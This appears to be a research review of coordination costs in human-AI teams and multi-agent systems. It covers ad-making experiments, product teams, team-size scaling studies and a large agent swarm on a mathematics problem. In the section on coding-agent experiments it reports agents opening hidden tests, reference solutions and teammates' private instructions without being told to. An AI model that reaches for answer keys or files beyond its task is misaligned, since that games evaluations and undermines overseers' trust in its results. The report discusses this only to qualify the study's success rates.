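A separate group of 1,168 people rated the ads on a seven-point scale. The text of ads made with an agent scored 0.32 points higher and the images 0.14 points lower, while raters said they were about equally likely to click. Ju and Aral suggest that human pairs argued until they found images both of them liked, whereas GPT-4o was good at writing copy and poor at judging pictures. Ads made with an agent were also more alike. The researchers converted each ad's wording into numbers representing its meaning and measured how far each ad lay from its group's average. That distance was about 0.3 for human pairs and 0.09 smaller for people with agents.

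In early 2025 the researchers ran about 2,000 of the ads on the social network X, where users saw them 4.9 million times and clicked 7,546 times. The two sets of ads did not differ detectably in cost per click, the share of viewers who clicked or how long people then spent reading the report. Ads with better text got more clicks, and Ju and Aral estimate that the agent's advantage in text raised the click rate by about 1 percent. Because the click rate was only 0.14 percent, it would take a very large campaign to notice that increase. On this evidence, the agent helped people make more ads of about the same commercial value, but with less variety.

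### What the extra messages were for

Ju and Aral used a small language model to label every message. They called messages about the content of the ads or the organisation of the session task-oriented, and messages that built rapport or expressed feelings interpersonal. People with an agent sent a larger share of task-oriented messages than people without one (about 46 percent versus 37) and a smaller share of interpersonal ones (about 46 percent versus 56).

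Ju and Aral conclude that agents significantly reduce the overhead of social coordination. The shares of interpersonal and task-oriented messages support that better than the counts do. People with an agent sent many more messages overall, so these averages imply that the number of interpersonal messages per person rose slightly, from about 13 to about 16, while the number of task-oriented ones doubled from about 8 to 16. People were still sociable with the agent, although nearly all of them recognised it as a machine. The agent's instructions to text informally and keep the person engaged may have encouraged this.

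Whether a message adds overhead depends on what work it replaces. When one participant asked the agent, "Can you generate an image with a professional looking person at a desk?", the request replaced work the participant would otherwise have done, so its overhead is the time it took to write minus the time it saved. If a headline takes two minutes to write and one minute to explain, the explanation adds a message but saves a minute. An apology for being away, or a discussion of whether the background should be blue or green, replaces no work that a lone worker would do. Such messages maintain a relationship or a shared understanding, and they are overhead by definition, although they may save time later.

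In this experiment, a person with an agent sent about 13 more messages and made about 1,030 fewer edits. If one edit is roughly one keystroke, the person typed less overall as long as the extra messages averaged under about 80 characters. The person also finished two more ads in the same time.

However, someone has to read what the agent sends. Subtracting the participants' messages from the total of 182,607 leaves about 90 agent messages per session, or between two and three for every one the person wrote. At ten words per message and a reading speed of 240 words a minute, reading them would take nearly four minutes, a tenth of the session. Much of this traffic came from the prompt, which told the agent, in capital letters, to take no action without consulting the user and to ask for confirmation before each one. These requests are overhead because they neither replace work nor build a relationship,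 but they keep the person in control. An agent allowed to act more freely would presumably send far fewer messages but leave its partner more to check at the end.

Message content was associated with different results depending on whether the partner was a human or an agent. In human pairs, participants whose share of interpersonal messages was ten percentage points higher submitted about 0.4 more ads, a tenth of the average, while those whose share of task-oriented messages was ten points higher submitted about 0.4 fewer. Among people paired with an agent, those whose messages focused more on the task made ads with higher ratings for both text and images, and those who chatted more made ads with lower ratings.

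Ju and Aral also write that task-oriented talk raised productivity when people worked with an agent, but their coefficients give that claim little support. They imply a difference of only half an ad between someone who sent only task-oriented messages and someone who sent none. The relation with quality is clearer. These relations need not be causal, however, because the researchers randomly assigned partners but not conversation styles. A human pair that is already doing well has more time for jokes, and long experience with AI tools may lead someone to write both terse instructions and good ads.

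In human pairs, task-oriented messages fell from 41 percent of all messages in the first third of the session to 31 percent in the last third, while in pairs with an agent they stayed at about 55 percent throughout. Two people seem to settle how they will work and then need to discuss it less. Similarly, group work in the telecommunications project shrank over the months, according to its time sheets. Although the agent could see the whole history of the session, its partner kept giving directions, as if each task needed a new briefing.

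Trust in the agent grew during the session. In the three minutes after a participant first praised the agent's work, the agent's share of the writing rose by 6.6 percentage points. Praise between two people had no such effect. Participants who handed the most writing to the agent got better ratings for their text, but their ads were more alike and they submitted somewhat fewer.

### Replacing a teammate in a video game

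In *Super Mario Meets AI*, Dell'Acqua, Kogut and Perkowski (2025) studied what happens when an automated player replaces someone a team has already played with, a change Ju and Aral's participants did not experience. Their 110 two-person teams played 12 one-minute rounds of a Nintendo Switch game in which partners collect ingredients for a recipe. Two teams shared a screen and formed a "firm" of four, and all four players had to avoid running into each other. After six rounds, the researchers replaced one member of some teams with the game's built-in computer player. They measured how many ingredients each team collected and surveyed the players at the midpoint and the end.

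The AI was an old, narrow system, the computer player from a game released in 2018. It is not a language model and cannot talk, but playing alone it collected 7.5 ingredients a round, against 6.4 for the average person, according to Harvard Business Review's *When AI Teammates Come on Board* (2024), an interview with Kogut. Only 3 percent of the human players did better.

Teams that received this stronger player collected 8 percent fewer ingredients in the first round after the change than teams that had kept their members. The gap halved over the next four rounds and was gone by the last. Columbia Business School's *Understanding How AI Affects Team Performance* explains that people playing with the computer player anticipated one another's movements less well and bumped into teammates more often. Although the whole team shared the bonus, they also tried less hard and trusted their team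 less, and 84 percent said they preferred a human partner. In Steiner's terms, the teams suffered both coordination and motivation losses.

Any change of personnel might cause a temporary dip in performance, and Gren's account of groups that fall back to an earlier stage would predict one. Kogut answers that the computer player also affected other teams. All-human teams that shared a screen with a team containing the computer player collected less in the first round after the change, and they accounted for half of the firm's total loss. This argument needs a comparison with new human players, and according to an earlier abstract of *Super Mario Meets AI*, the researchers also introduced some at random. Kogut says that only the computer player disturbed the neighbouring team.

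Teams of skilled players collected slightly more after gaining the computer player, while low- and medium-skilled teams collected less. Columbia's account suggests that skilled teams had routines that could accommodate an automated member.

This result complements the advertising experiment because players here could coordinate only by watching and predicting. They couldn't tell the computer player to keep to the left, for example. A language-model agent can take such an instruction, so a modern team should be able to avoid some of these collisions by communicating, but that requires the kind of messages that Ju and Aral counted.

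### Adding a chatbot to product teams

*The Cybernetic Teammate* (Dell'Acqua, Ayoubi and colleagues, 2025) includes people working alone, which the advertising experiment did not. Between May and July 2024, 791 professionals at Procter & Gamble, the consumer goods company, spent a day developing proposals for real problems in their own business units. The paper compares four randomly assigned arrangements: one person, a pair, one person with AI, and a pair with AI. Each pair worked over video and consisted of one person from research and development and one from the commercial side. The AI was a chatbot built on GPT-4, or GPT-4o in the July sessions. It answered prompts and did not edit shared work, so it was not an agent in the sense used here.

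Expert judges scored the proposals without knowing who had produced them. Compared with individuals without AI, pairs without AI scored 0.24 standard deviations higher, individuals with AI 0.37 higher, and pairs with AI 0.39 higher. Adding a second person therefore raised the average score by 0.24 standard deviations without AI but by only 0.02 with it. A pair used twice as many working hours as one person, so for average quality, adding a second person was a poor use of time when the first already had the chatbot.

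The strongest case for keeping pairs is that about 15 percent of the proposals from pairs with AI ranked in the top tenth of all submissions, against about 8 percent of those from individuals with AI. But a pair uses two people to make one proposal. If the same two people had worked separately, each with the chatbot, and their chances were independent, the probability that at least one reached the top tenth would also have been about 15 percent.

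That calculation overstates the benefit of working separately, because someone still has to pick the better of the two proposals, and people without AI did best at picking. Participants first came up with five ideas and then chose one to develop. Pairs without AI chose their best idea about half the time, whereas those with AI did so about 37 percent of the time. The researchers suggest that this is because a human partner objects while a chatbot tends to agree, though they did not test this. If they are right, conversation between colleagues provides some quality control that a count of messages would record as overhead. Proposals made with AI were also more similar to one another, as the advertisements were.

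Without AI, the pairs' proposals tended to be either technical or commercial, which the researchers read as a sign that one partner's perspective had dominated. With AI, the proposals were spread more evenly between the two. If that reading is right, the chatbot improved how the partners shared their knowledge, as well as saving them time.

### Teams of three or more

In a team of three, one member can miss what the other two have agreed, and there is little controlled evidence on that situation. *Teaming in the AI Era* (2025) put 54 people into teams of three that worked on three ten-minute tasks over Slack, a workplace chat service. Some teams had an AI agent that gave them feedback on their communication. Those teams scored 62 percent on the tasks and the others 60.4 percent, but 18 teams are far too few to establish a difference that small. The agent also did none of the team's work,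 so the experiment is more relevant to coaching than to mixed teams.

Kotalwar, Das and Rosé (2026), in *Searching for Synergy in Shared Workspace Human-AI Collaboration*, varied the make-up of teams over 1,482 sessions of data-analysis problems. Extra collaborators could lower performance when nothing structured their cooperation. Performance improved when the researchers added a shared memory and required a designated member to approve certain actions, most clearly in teams of three. Brooks would expect this pattern, but the human members were simulated and did not get bored, resent a machine or go on leave. The study is therefore evidence about how information flows through a team, but it provides little evidence about how much human time is lost.

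*The Social Blindspot in Human-AI Collaboration* (2025) comes closer to the experiment that is needed. It randomly assigned groups of three to be all human or to include one or two AI agents. However, its sessions were short, and it studied how a supportive or contrarian persona changes a group's tone and turn-taking. Larger experiments should now be easier to run. *Pairit* (2026) describes a newer version of Ju and Aral's platform that lets researchers combine any number of people and agents in one session.

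### From forty minutes to a lasting team

The experiments differ in ways that matter for a team that works together for months.

| Study | Who worked together | For how long | AI | Could the AI change shared work? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ju and Aral | Two people, or one person and an agent | 40 minutes | GPT-4o, 2024 | Yes |
| Dell'Acqua and colleagues, video game | Two-person teams, two to a firm | 12 one-minute rounds | Computer player from a 2018 game | Yes, but it could not talk |
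| *The Cybernetic Teammate* | One or two people, with or without AI | One day | GPT-4 and GPT-4o, 2024 | No |
| *Teaming in the AI Era* | Three people, with or without a coach | Three ten-minute tasks | Chat agent, 2025 | No |

The 50 percent gain applies to work that nobody has to combine. Each advertisement stood alone, and the window cleared after every submission. A software team's tenth change has to work with the previous nine, and the delays that Herbsleb and Grinter traced arose when separate pieces had to fit together.

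Short sessions exaggerate how much novelty hurts performance, since the drop in the video game disappeared within six minutes of play. They also understate the value of people talking to each other, because strangers who will never meet again have little use for trust. Interpersonal talk was associated with more ads even under those conditions, and it might matter much more over a year. A short experiment therefore cannot establish whether its estimate of overhead is too high or too low.

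Experiments with pairs also don't show the effects on colleagues outside the conversation. When one person instructs an agent, the rest of the team may need to know what was asked and why. Of these experiments, only the video game included such colleagues, and their performance accounted for half the loss.

Some of these findings depend more than others on the age of the AI. GPT-4o judged images poorly, but newer models may not. The message counts were also affected by the agent having to ask permission. In Anthropic's transcripts, people sent fewer messages per session as 2025 went on, which suggests that newer agents need less steering. The benefit two people get from knowing each other is less likely to change, because better software does not alter it.

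In *Working with Agentic 'Teammates'*, Qadri, Denton and colleagues (2026) similarly criticize the research as a whole because most studies put strangers together for short tasks with a single-user chatbot, a video-game bot or a person pretending to be an AI. *Scaffolding Human-AI Collaboration* (2026), a field experiment with 388 employees of the clothing retailer Gap Inc., used a real workplace but studied pairs within a single day.

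Qadri and colleagues followed an agent that worked in more than 20 existing teams at a large technology company for five months. It had its own account, remembered each team's context, and could file bugs, schedule meetings and join discussions without being asked. The study had no control group, and its evidence comes from interviews with 17 people in 11 of the teams. The researchers and the agent's developers all work at Google. The developers co-authored the paper but saw only anonymised quotations and the final findings.

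The agent had the technical abilities it needed but still disrupted work because it could not pick up the teams' unwritten practices. People disagreed about what it was and how to treat it, and each decided separately. Many thought it should gradually earn its freedom to act. This looks like Gren's renegotiation of roles, except that the agent took no part in it.

Some of the coordination work in these teams involves deciding who may know what, which a two-person experiment doesn't require. Each team needed an administrator to decide which folders and documents the agent could open. Members could choose whether the agent could message them privately, and they could tag any message to stop the agent from reading it. These decisions take each person little time, but they recur.

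Agents may also reduce how much colleagues talk to each other. In *AI-Induced Social Erosion* (2026), people read descriptions of workplace situations and rated how likely they would be to ask a colleague for help. They gave lower ratings when the situation involved using AI for the task, especially for brainstorming but also for proofreading. The situations were imagined, but engineers at Anthropic have also reported getting fewer questions from junior colleagues. A team would immediately notice fewer interruptions. If some of the unasked questions would have exposed a dependency between two people's work, the harm would appear later, as the software failures that Cataldo and Herbsleb associated with missed conversations.

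## How communication grows as agents are added

A multi-agent system consists of several AI agents that work on one task and can share information. Coordination overhead is easy to study in these systems because the software that runs them can log every message with its sender, recipient, length and time. Researchers who study human teams have to rely on time sheets, surveys and commit histories, which miss most conversation.

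Messages between agents consume tokens, add to computing bills and take time, but they do not use employees' working hours. Each message an agent reads also takes up some of the limited amount of text that its model can consider at once. A team of agents can therefore finish later than a single agent, or produce something worse.

### Arrangements and what they cost

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared four ways of arranging a team. Independent agents work separately, and a final step joins their answers. In an all-to-all team, every agent can message every other, usually over several rounds of debate. In a team with a central coordinator, one agent divides the task among the others and merges the results, and the others talk only to that agent. A hybrid team has a coordinator but also allows some direct messages between workers. In a hierarchy,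 which the paper did not test, the coordinator talks to a few leads and each lead talks to a small group.

In the channel model, each member of an all-to-all team spends a share c(n − 1) of its time coordinating, where c is the share that one channel takes. A hierarchy has far fewer channels. Every member except the one at the top reports to exactly one other, so a team of n has n − 1 channels. Each channel takes c from the member at either end, which comes to 2c(n − 1) for the whole team. Averaged over n members, the share is

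2c(n − 1)/n.

Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026), in *Avalon-M1*, use this formula for teams of agents. With c = 0.02, the two arrangements compare as follows.

| Team size | Average time spent coordinating, all-to-all | Average time spent coordinating, hierarchy |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 8% | 3.2% |
| 10 | 18% | 3.6% |
| 25 | 48% | 3.8% |
| 50 | 98% | 3.9% |

Let c be the share of working time that each member spends on each person they communicate with. If c is 2%, fifty members in a hierarchy do the work of about 48 who don't have to communicate, while fifty who all talk to each other do the work of one. However large a hierarchy grows, its members spend on average less than 2c of their time communicating.

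The communication load is uneven. One coordinator with 49 workers has 49 channels and spends 98 percent of its time on them, while each worker spends 2 percent. Adding a level of leads spreads the load more evenly. If the coordinator has seven leads, each in charge of six workers, the team still has 50 members, but nobody has more than seven channels, so the busiest members spend 14 percent of their time on them. The average is 3.9 percent in both cases.

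The formula also assigns every channel the same amount of time, regardless of traffic. A worker who needs a fact from a worker in another group has to send the request through a lead, the coordinator and a second lead. This uses four channels instead of one, and the request may lose detail at every step. A hierarchy keeps communication overhead low only if agents can find most of what they need within their own group.

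### Counting messages between coding agents

In *When Agents Coordinate*, Destefanis and Aste (2026) logged 1,902 runs in which teams of Claude Sonnet 4.6 agents wrote small Python programs. One task split the specification of a single function into four parts and gave them to different agents, so the team had to put the specification back together. In the other, each agent was responsible for consecutive steps in a processing chain and had to agree with its neighbours on what passed between them.

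On the shared specification, the number of messages rose steeply with team size. The table counts each direction between two agents as a separate pair, so eight agents have 56 ordered pairs, twice their 28 channels.

| Agents | Messages per run | Ordered pairs | Messages per ordered pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6.1 | 2 | 3.1 |
| 4 | 28.5 | 12 | 2.4 |
| 8 | 71.3 | 56 | 1.3 |

Total messages rose almost twelvefold, while messages per pair fell by more than half. Destefanis and Aste attribute much of the growth to an opening exchange in which agents contact each teammate once. In one round of data collection, 90 percent of the pairs that ever exchanged messages had done so within the first fifth of the messaging period. In another round with identical prompts, eight-agent teams took about three fifths of the period to reach that share. The logs did not include message content, so "opening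 exchange" means only that a pair made contact for the first time.

After that, the number of teammates an agent kept talking to depended on the task. In eight-agent teams, agents had repeated exchanges with an average of 5.5 of their seven teammates when they shared a specification, but with only three when they worked on a chain. The channel model's assumption that every pair communicates is therefore close to true for some tasks and far off for others, even with the same AI model and number of agents.

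The fall in messages per pair is less certain than the table suggests, because the table covers only one of two rounds. Destefanis and Aste fitted a growth exponent to each. Messages grew roughly as team size to the power 1.76 in the round shown and 2.44 in the other. At the higher rate, going from two agents to eight multiplies messages by 29 and ordered pairs by 28, so messages per pair would hardly change. On the chain, the exponent was about 1.92 in both rounds, and messages per pair roughly halved.

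In a longer chain of sixteen steps, the number of messages stopped growing once teams reached eight agents. Teams of four sent 21 messages, while teams of eight and teams of sixteen each sent 47. Destefanis and Aste conclude that adding agents to the largest teams requires no extra messages, because agents switch from addressing one colleague to broadcasting to everyone. That is true of messages sent, but agents also have to read them. Teams of eight sent about 12 broadcasts and 35 direct messages. If every agent read every broadcast, they read about 120 messages per run, or 15 per agent. Teams of sixteen sent 34 broadcasts and 12 direct messages, so on the same assumption they read about 520, or 33 per agent. The reading load per agent therefore roughly doubled when the team doubled, as the all-to-all formula predicts.

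Surplus agents made the overhead worse. The shared specification had only four parts, so four members of each eight-agent team held none of it. They sent 62 percent of the messages because they had to ask the others for everything. Brooks worried about newcomers taking up colleagues' time while they learn, and surplus agents seem to use up extra tokens in a similar way.

Shared files reduced the traffic in some cases. An agent can write a file once for any number of teammates to read, whereas a direct message has one recipient. When the researchers required teams to coordinate through files, eight-agent teams on the shared specification produced about 42 percent fewer output tokens. On the chain, where agents already passed their work along in files, the same rule raised output by 10 percent at eight agents.

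Telling one agent in its prompt that it was the coordinator had no visible effect on who talked to whom, and it did not reliably raise success. A team that wants the low overhead of a hierarchy probably has to build the reporting lines into the software instead of describing them in a prompt.

The success rates from this study are less reliable than the message counts. Every team in the table above succeeded in all ten runs, but the researchers had left the hidden tests and a reference solution in folders the agents could reach. Across the main experiments, agents opened the tests in 234 runs and the solution in 77, without being told to look. Each combination of settings had only ten runs, so its success rate has a margin of error of about 30 percentage points. In the overstaffed teams, the effect of team size also can't be separated from the effect of agents having no work.

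Destefanis and Aste then repeated the most important eight-agent settings 244 times with dummy files in place of the real ones. The results for coordinators and shared files held up, and agents still opened the dummy test file in 80 percent of runs. The repeat did not compare team sizes, but it suggests that 71 messages may be a low figure for eight agents. Teams in the repeat sent about 119 on the same version of the task when they did not have to use files. Agents opened teammates' private instructions in 129 of the original runs, and an agent that can read those instructions has less to ask.

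### Time spent coordinating in a trained team

Zarov and colleagues, at the company General Reasoning, measured coordination as a share of working time, the quantity the formulas describe. They trained one language model to act as a small firm, in which a CEO agent hires up to eight specialists, all copies of the same model. The agents share files, a message board and an archive of documents, and during training all received the same reward for the team's result. The researchers deliberately chose a model well below the frontier, with 120 billion parameters.

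The study counted an agent's time as coordination when the agent acted on other agents or on the shared organisation, for example by posting messages, hiring, or reading the archive. It excluded time spent waiting. The sample was 12,852 runs from the end of training, in 15 software-building environments and six betting ones.

Coordination took 12 percent of working time when teams were allowed one specialist, 27 percent with four and 30 percent with eight. The measured share rose by about a seventh between five members and nine, compared with a predicted rise of a ninth for a hierarchy and a doubling for an all-to-all team. The hierarchy formula explained 88 percent of the variation between team sizes, while the all-to-all formula fitted worse than a flat line. The fitted value of c for the hierarchy was about 0.16, eight times the 0.02 in the table above, so a trained team of agents may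 spend much more of its time on each channel than the table assumes.

In the larger teams, specialists spent about 12 percent of their time dealing with each other by the end of training, up from about 5 percent at the start. At every team size, they spent between 0.9 and 3.1 percent dealing with the CEO, so the teams did not really communicate like a hierarchy. Coordination time per agent would level off in the same way whenever each agent keeps a limited number of contacts, whoever they are. Excluding archive use from coordination lowers the average share of time each agent spends on it from 21 to 12.5 percent and reduces the hierarchy formula's advantage.

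Teams with two to four specialists scored best when coordination took 5 to 15 percent of their time, and teams with five to eight scored best at 15 to 20 percent. Teams of both sizes scored below average when they spent almost no time on coordination or more than 40 percent. On average, the larger teams spent more time coordinating than their best range, which could mean that they talked too much or that hard problems need more discussion. Zarov and colleagues cannot tell which, because they did not assign the amount of coordination at random. The differences in score were also small.

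### When several agents do better than one

None of this shows that a team is worth having. To test that, Kim and colleagues gave teams and lone agents the same tools, prompts and total computing budget. They ran nine models on six sets of tasks, for a total of 260 configurations. The gains and losses in the table are relative to the lone agent, so the 80.8 percent gain in financial analysis means the average score rose from 34.9 to 63.1 percent.

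| Task | Lone agent's score | Best arrangement | Worst arrangement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +80.8% (coordinator) | +57% (independent) |
| Web research | 31.8% | +9.2% (all-to-all) | −35% (independent) |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | +5.6% (all-to-all) | −11% (independent) |
| Fixing software bugs | 52.2% | −2.1% (hybrid) | −14.9% (independent) |
| Command-line tasks | 34.4% | +1.7% (independent) | −19.2% (coordinator) |
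| Crafting objects in Minecraft | 56.8% | −39.1% (hybrid) | −70.0% (independent) |

Financial analysis is easy to divide among agents. One agent can read the news about a company while another goes through its regulatory filings and a third looks at its operations, and a coordinator can combine the findings. Crafting tasks don't divide as well. To make a stone wall in Minecraft, a lone agent looked up the recipe, moved the materials and crafted the wall in three turns. A team gave the recipe to one agent, the inventory to a second and the crafting to a third, although only the crafting needed a separate worker. The team then used its fixed budget on messages that the task hardly needed.

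Apart from the effect of divisibility, Kim and colleagues found that extra agents tended to reduce performance once a lone agent scored above about 45 percent. Tasks with many tools also seemed to suit teams less well. The first finding is better supported, because only it held up after they adjusted for similarities among results from the same set of tasks. It arises partly because a higher score leaves less room to improve. An agent that scores 63 percent alone can gain at most 59 percent in relative terms, while one that scores 35 percent can gain up to 187 percent. A low score doesn't guarantee a gain, as the command-line tasks show.

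Their statistical model picked the best arrangement for 87 percent of the configurations held back for testing, but it explained only about 37 percent of the variation in scores. It is therefore more useful for choosing an arrangement than for estimating how much a team will gain.

Coordination took up many of the turns. A lone agent took 7.2 turns on average, independent agents took 11.4 in total, all-to-all teams 26.1, coordinated teams 27.7 and hybrid teams 44.3. Coordinated teams took no fewer turns than all-to-all teams, as the channel model predicts for teams this small. Three agents that all talk to each other have three channels, and so does a coordinator with three workers. A coordinator reduces the number of channels only in larger teams.

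Zarov and colleagues got a more positive result with their trained model, as a CEO agent with up to eight specialists beat a lone agent on 12 of 16 sets of tasks, by an average of 3.6 percentage points. The score on advanced mathematical proofs rose from 23.8 to 39.0 percent, but the coding tasks did not improve. The teams used more tokens, and a lone agent with the same number of tokens achieved about four fifths of the gain. The clearest benefit was speed, since the team reached similar scores in about a third of the time.

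Training seems to matter a great deal. Two other models placed in the same organisation both did worse than they had alone on 12 of the 16 sets of tasks. Poor results for teams of off-the-shelf models may therefore reflect a skill the models have not learned, as well as overhead that no team can avoid.

They also found that doubling the number of specialists raised lines of code by about a third on average, by about 58 percent when the task was open-ended, and by about 24 percent when it had a fixed specification. In the open-source projects that Gote and colleagues studied, doubling the number of people raised total output by 40 to 56 percent. The comparison is loose, because lines of code are a poor measure of progress and leaving the CEO out of the count of specialists makes the agents' gains look smaller. Still, it suggests that adding agents brings diminishing returns, as adding people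 does.

### Is there a best number of agents?

Two 2026 studies suggest a specific best team size, but neither is strong evidence for it. In *Scaling Behavior of Single LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems* (Li, Gu and colleagues, 2026), teams of one to eight agents discussed exam questions for three rounds. Each agent spoke in turn and read everything the others had said, so the number of tokens grew with the square of the team size. On some subjects, accuracy peaked at around four agents and then fell, in an inverted U.

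The pattern also appeared when the researchers padded the conversation with filler so that every team had the same amount of text to read. They conclude that coordination, not the length of the text, caused the decline. In a debate-style arrangement, accuracy also peaked in two subjects, but in philosophy it only fell as the team grew.

The samples were small, with 17 questions per subject, each asked three times. In algebra, one model got 31 of 51 answers right with two agents (61 percent), 37 with four (73 percent) and 33 with eight (65 percent). The models were versions of Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 from 2024, and the smaller ones got steadily worse as agents were added. On hard reasoning questions, one agent working step by step matched or beat the best team. The questions also needed no tools or outside information, so a second agent had little to contribute.

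In *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems*, Wu, Liang and Hu (2026) had between one and 32 agents build eight web applications, using a preview version of the model Kimi K2. They found that the number of tokens per agent was lowest at around eight agents, which they treat as the most efficient team size.

Average tokens per agent can be a misleading measure. If one agent uses 10,000 tokens to build an application and two agents use 16,000 to build the same one, the average falls to 8,000 even though the total rises by 60 percent. An added agent lowers the average whenever it uses fewer tokens than its teammates averaged, even if it contributes nothing. The average also doesn't account for the application's quality. In the experiment, total tokens rose with every increase in team size, so a single agent was the most efficient choice unless larger teams improved quality or speed.

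Wu and colleagues also tested an arrangement named after Brooks's "surgical team", in which one person does the critical work and others support them. Their version has a central coordinator and specialists that communicate mostly through it. On five applications, it completed 86 percent of the required functions, compared with 82 percent for Claude Code. It used about the same number of tokens but took 215 seconds, compared with 160 for Claude Code. Five tasks are too few to establish a four-point difference. The extra time matters more, because working in parallel is supposed to save time.

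The teams that Zarov and colleagues trained moved toward a similar structure without being told to. During training, the share of opening plans that split a program into components fell from 71 to 36 percent, while the share that gave one agent the main code and others the testing and review rose from 22 to 49 percent.

### When agents hold different information

The exam questions and web applications gave every agent access to the whole problem. Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *SILO-BENCH*, tested the opposite case. They split data evenly among two to 100 agents and asked the team for an answer that depended on all of it. They then compared the team with a single agent that had all the data, and defined the relative coordination cost as

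1 − (team's success rate ÷ single agent's success rate).

If a lone agent succeeds 90 percent of the time and a team 45 percent, the relative drop in success rate is 50 percent. The table gives the results for GPT-OSS-120B. The other two models in the study were DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-Next-80B.

| Agents | Combining partial results, such as finding the largest number | Passing results between neighbours, such as a running total | Tasks where anyone may need anything, such as sorting |
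|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 15% | 31% | 49% |
| 10 | 33% | 70% | 85% |
| 50 | 46% | 80% | 100% |
| 100 | 50% | 62% | 100% |

Even two agents sorting a list together succeeded only half as often as a single agent. The bottom rows are harder to interpret because Liu and colleagues gave each agent the same amount of data at every team size, so the total grew with the team and the lone agent struggled too. With 100 agents' worth of data, the lone agent succeeded only 20 percent of the time at finding the largest number and similar problems, and the team succeeded 10 percent of the time. The 62 percent at the bottom of the middle column is likewise the relative drop from a lone agent's 13 percent success rate to a team's 5 percent.

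The scoring also required every agent to report the correct answer. Most real work needs only one correct final product, so a practical team would probably face less overhead.

The message counts resemble those of Destefanis and Aste. Agents running on DeepSeek-V3.1 sent 2.8 messages per ordered pair in teams of two, 1.2 in teams of ten and 0.14 in teams of 100. In teams of ten or more, each agent sent between 11 and 14 messages on average, so the total grew roughly in proportion to team size. DeepSeek's average success rate fell from 61 percent with two agents to 18 percent with 100, and the most common failure was submitting an answer before gathering enough information. In one team of 100, an agent contacted 28 others before submitting a wrong answer. Fewer messages per pair may therefore mean that a team has found an efficient structure, such as a hierarchy, or that its members have stopped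 asking for information they need.

A coordinator did not solve this. On tasks such as sorting, teams did worse when one agent spontaneously took the lead, because that agent had to process everyone's data. The coordinator is also overloaded in the channel model, where one coordinator with 49 workers has no time left.

### How errors spread between agents

If an agent builds on a teammate's wrong result, the error reaches the final product even if every later step is correct. Kim and colleagues found that the amount of error amplification depends on how the team is arranged. Independent agents amplified errors by a factor of 17.2, compared with 7.8 for all-to-all teams, 5.1 for hybrids and 4.4 for teams with a coordinator.

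These figures are estimates, based on the length of the agents' logs, of how much extra work failures between agents cause, so they do not mean that independent agents make 17 times as many mistakes. Kim and colleagues also compared how often tasks failed, and found that teams failed about 1.1 to 1.3 times as often as a lone agent. Their overall success rates imply that independent agents failed 63.0 percent of tasks and lone agents 53.4 percent, a ratio of 1.18. Teams with a coordinator failed 53.7 percent, practically the same as a lone agent. The amplification figure also had no significant effect on performance in their statistical model.

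The ranking of the arrangements still makes sense. The system joined independent agents' answers together without comparing them or taking a vote, so it could not catch mistakes. A coordinator reads each contribution before using it. Teams with a coordinator left out a previously established fact in 8.3 percent of cases, compared with 24.1 percent for independent agents. Hybrid teams had the most misunderstandings between agents, at 12.4 percent, compared with 1.8 percent for teams with only a coordinator, so the extra channels created new errors.

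Other errors come from the way a team divides its work. In the study by Destefanis and Aste, an eight-step invoice calculation succeeded in nine out of ten runs with two agents and nine out of ten with four, but failed in all ten with eight. In the eight-agent teams, each agent handled one step. The agent calculating tax was instructed to pass on unrounded figures, and the next agent was instructed to round once at the end. In smaller teams, one agent had both instructions and could reconcile them. All ten of the eight-agent teams discussed rounding without settling it. Each agent could consider its own step correct, and the finished program ran without raising an error.

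This case resembles the missed conversations that Cataldo and Herbsleb linked to software failures, but here the conversation took place and still failed. Sending more messages can therefore only help so much. Either an agent with both instructions or a person checking the result has to be responsible for making the two pieces fit together.

### Why the results differ by task

Much of the disagreement among the studies comes from differences in what they compared. None of the models below is a frontier model as of late 2026.

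| Study | Models | Largest team | What the researchers compared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Destefanis and Aste | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 16 | Teams of different sizes |
| Zarov and colleagues | Their own 120-billion-parameter model | 9 | A team and one agent, with and without equal tokens |
| Kim and colleagues | GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and weaker models | 9 | A team and one agent with equal budgets |
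| Liu and colleagues | DeepSeek-V3.1, GPT-OSS-120B, Qwen3-Next-80B | 100 | A team with divided data and one agent with all of it |
| Li and colleagues | Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5, small and large | 8 | Teams of different sizes and one agent |
| Wu and colleagues | Kimi K2 preview | 32 | Tokens per agent |

Teams did best when agents could work on separate parts and someone could easily combine the results. Financial analysis fits this description, and so do mathematical proofs, where some agents can try different approaches while others look for gaps. Finding the largest number in a divided list nearly fits too, and it had the lowest coordination overhead in the tests by Liu and colleagues.

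Teams could do little in parallel when the work had to proceed in a fixed order. Such teams may send few messages, as on the chains, but each handover adds a place where things can go wrong. Work in which everyone needs to know everything needed the most communication, because the agents had to send each other information that a single agent would have read directly. Teams did no better than lone agents at fixing bugs in either study that compared them, which is relevant to mixed teams in software. But the coding tasks in these studies were mostly small enough for one agent to see all the relevant code, so they don't show what happens on a product too large for that.

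Better models should change some of this. The agents in Liu and colleagues' study often had all the data they needed but then made an arithmetic mistake, which newer models are less likely to do. If the 45 percent threshold holds, stronger models will also make teams unnecessary for many tasks that once justified them, and teams will be useful for harder problems instead. Agents that hold different parts of the information would still need to share it.

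### Ten thousand agents on one problem

The largest documented case is from September 2026, when OpenAI's agents solved the Navier–Stokes problem. Mathematicians had been trying for about 90 years to determine whether the equations for fluid flow can break down. According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), the group that found the proof had about 10,000 agents running at once, and the work took 88 hours. The agents ran on an internal model more capable than GPT-6 Astra, and therefore far stronger than any in the table above.

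A group of 10,000 members has about 50 million channels between pairs. The agents sent 2.7 million messages while working on the problem, so if each message went to one recipient, at most about 5 percent of those channels carried any traffic. For an agent to use all its channels in 88 hours, it would have an average of at most about 32 seconds for each, or 0.01 percent of its time. If all the messages came from this one group, each agent sent an average of about 270, or three an hour. The agents wrote about 130 billion tokens, or about 48,000 per message. They evidently put most of their effort into the work rather than into communicating, though the message count does not include the time they took to read messages.

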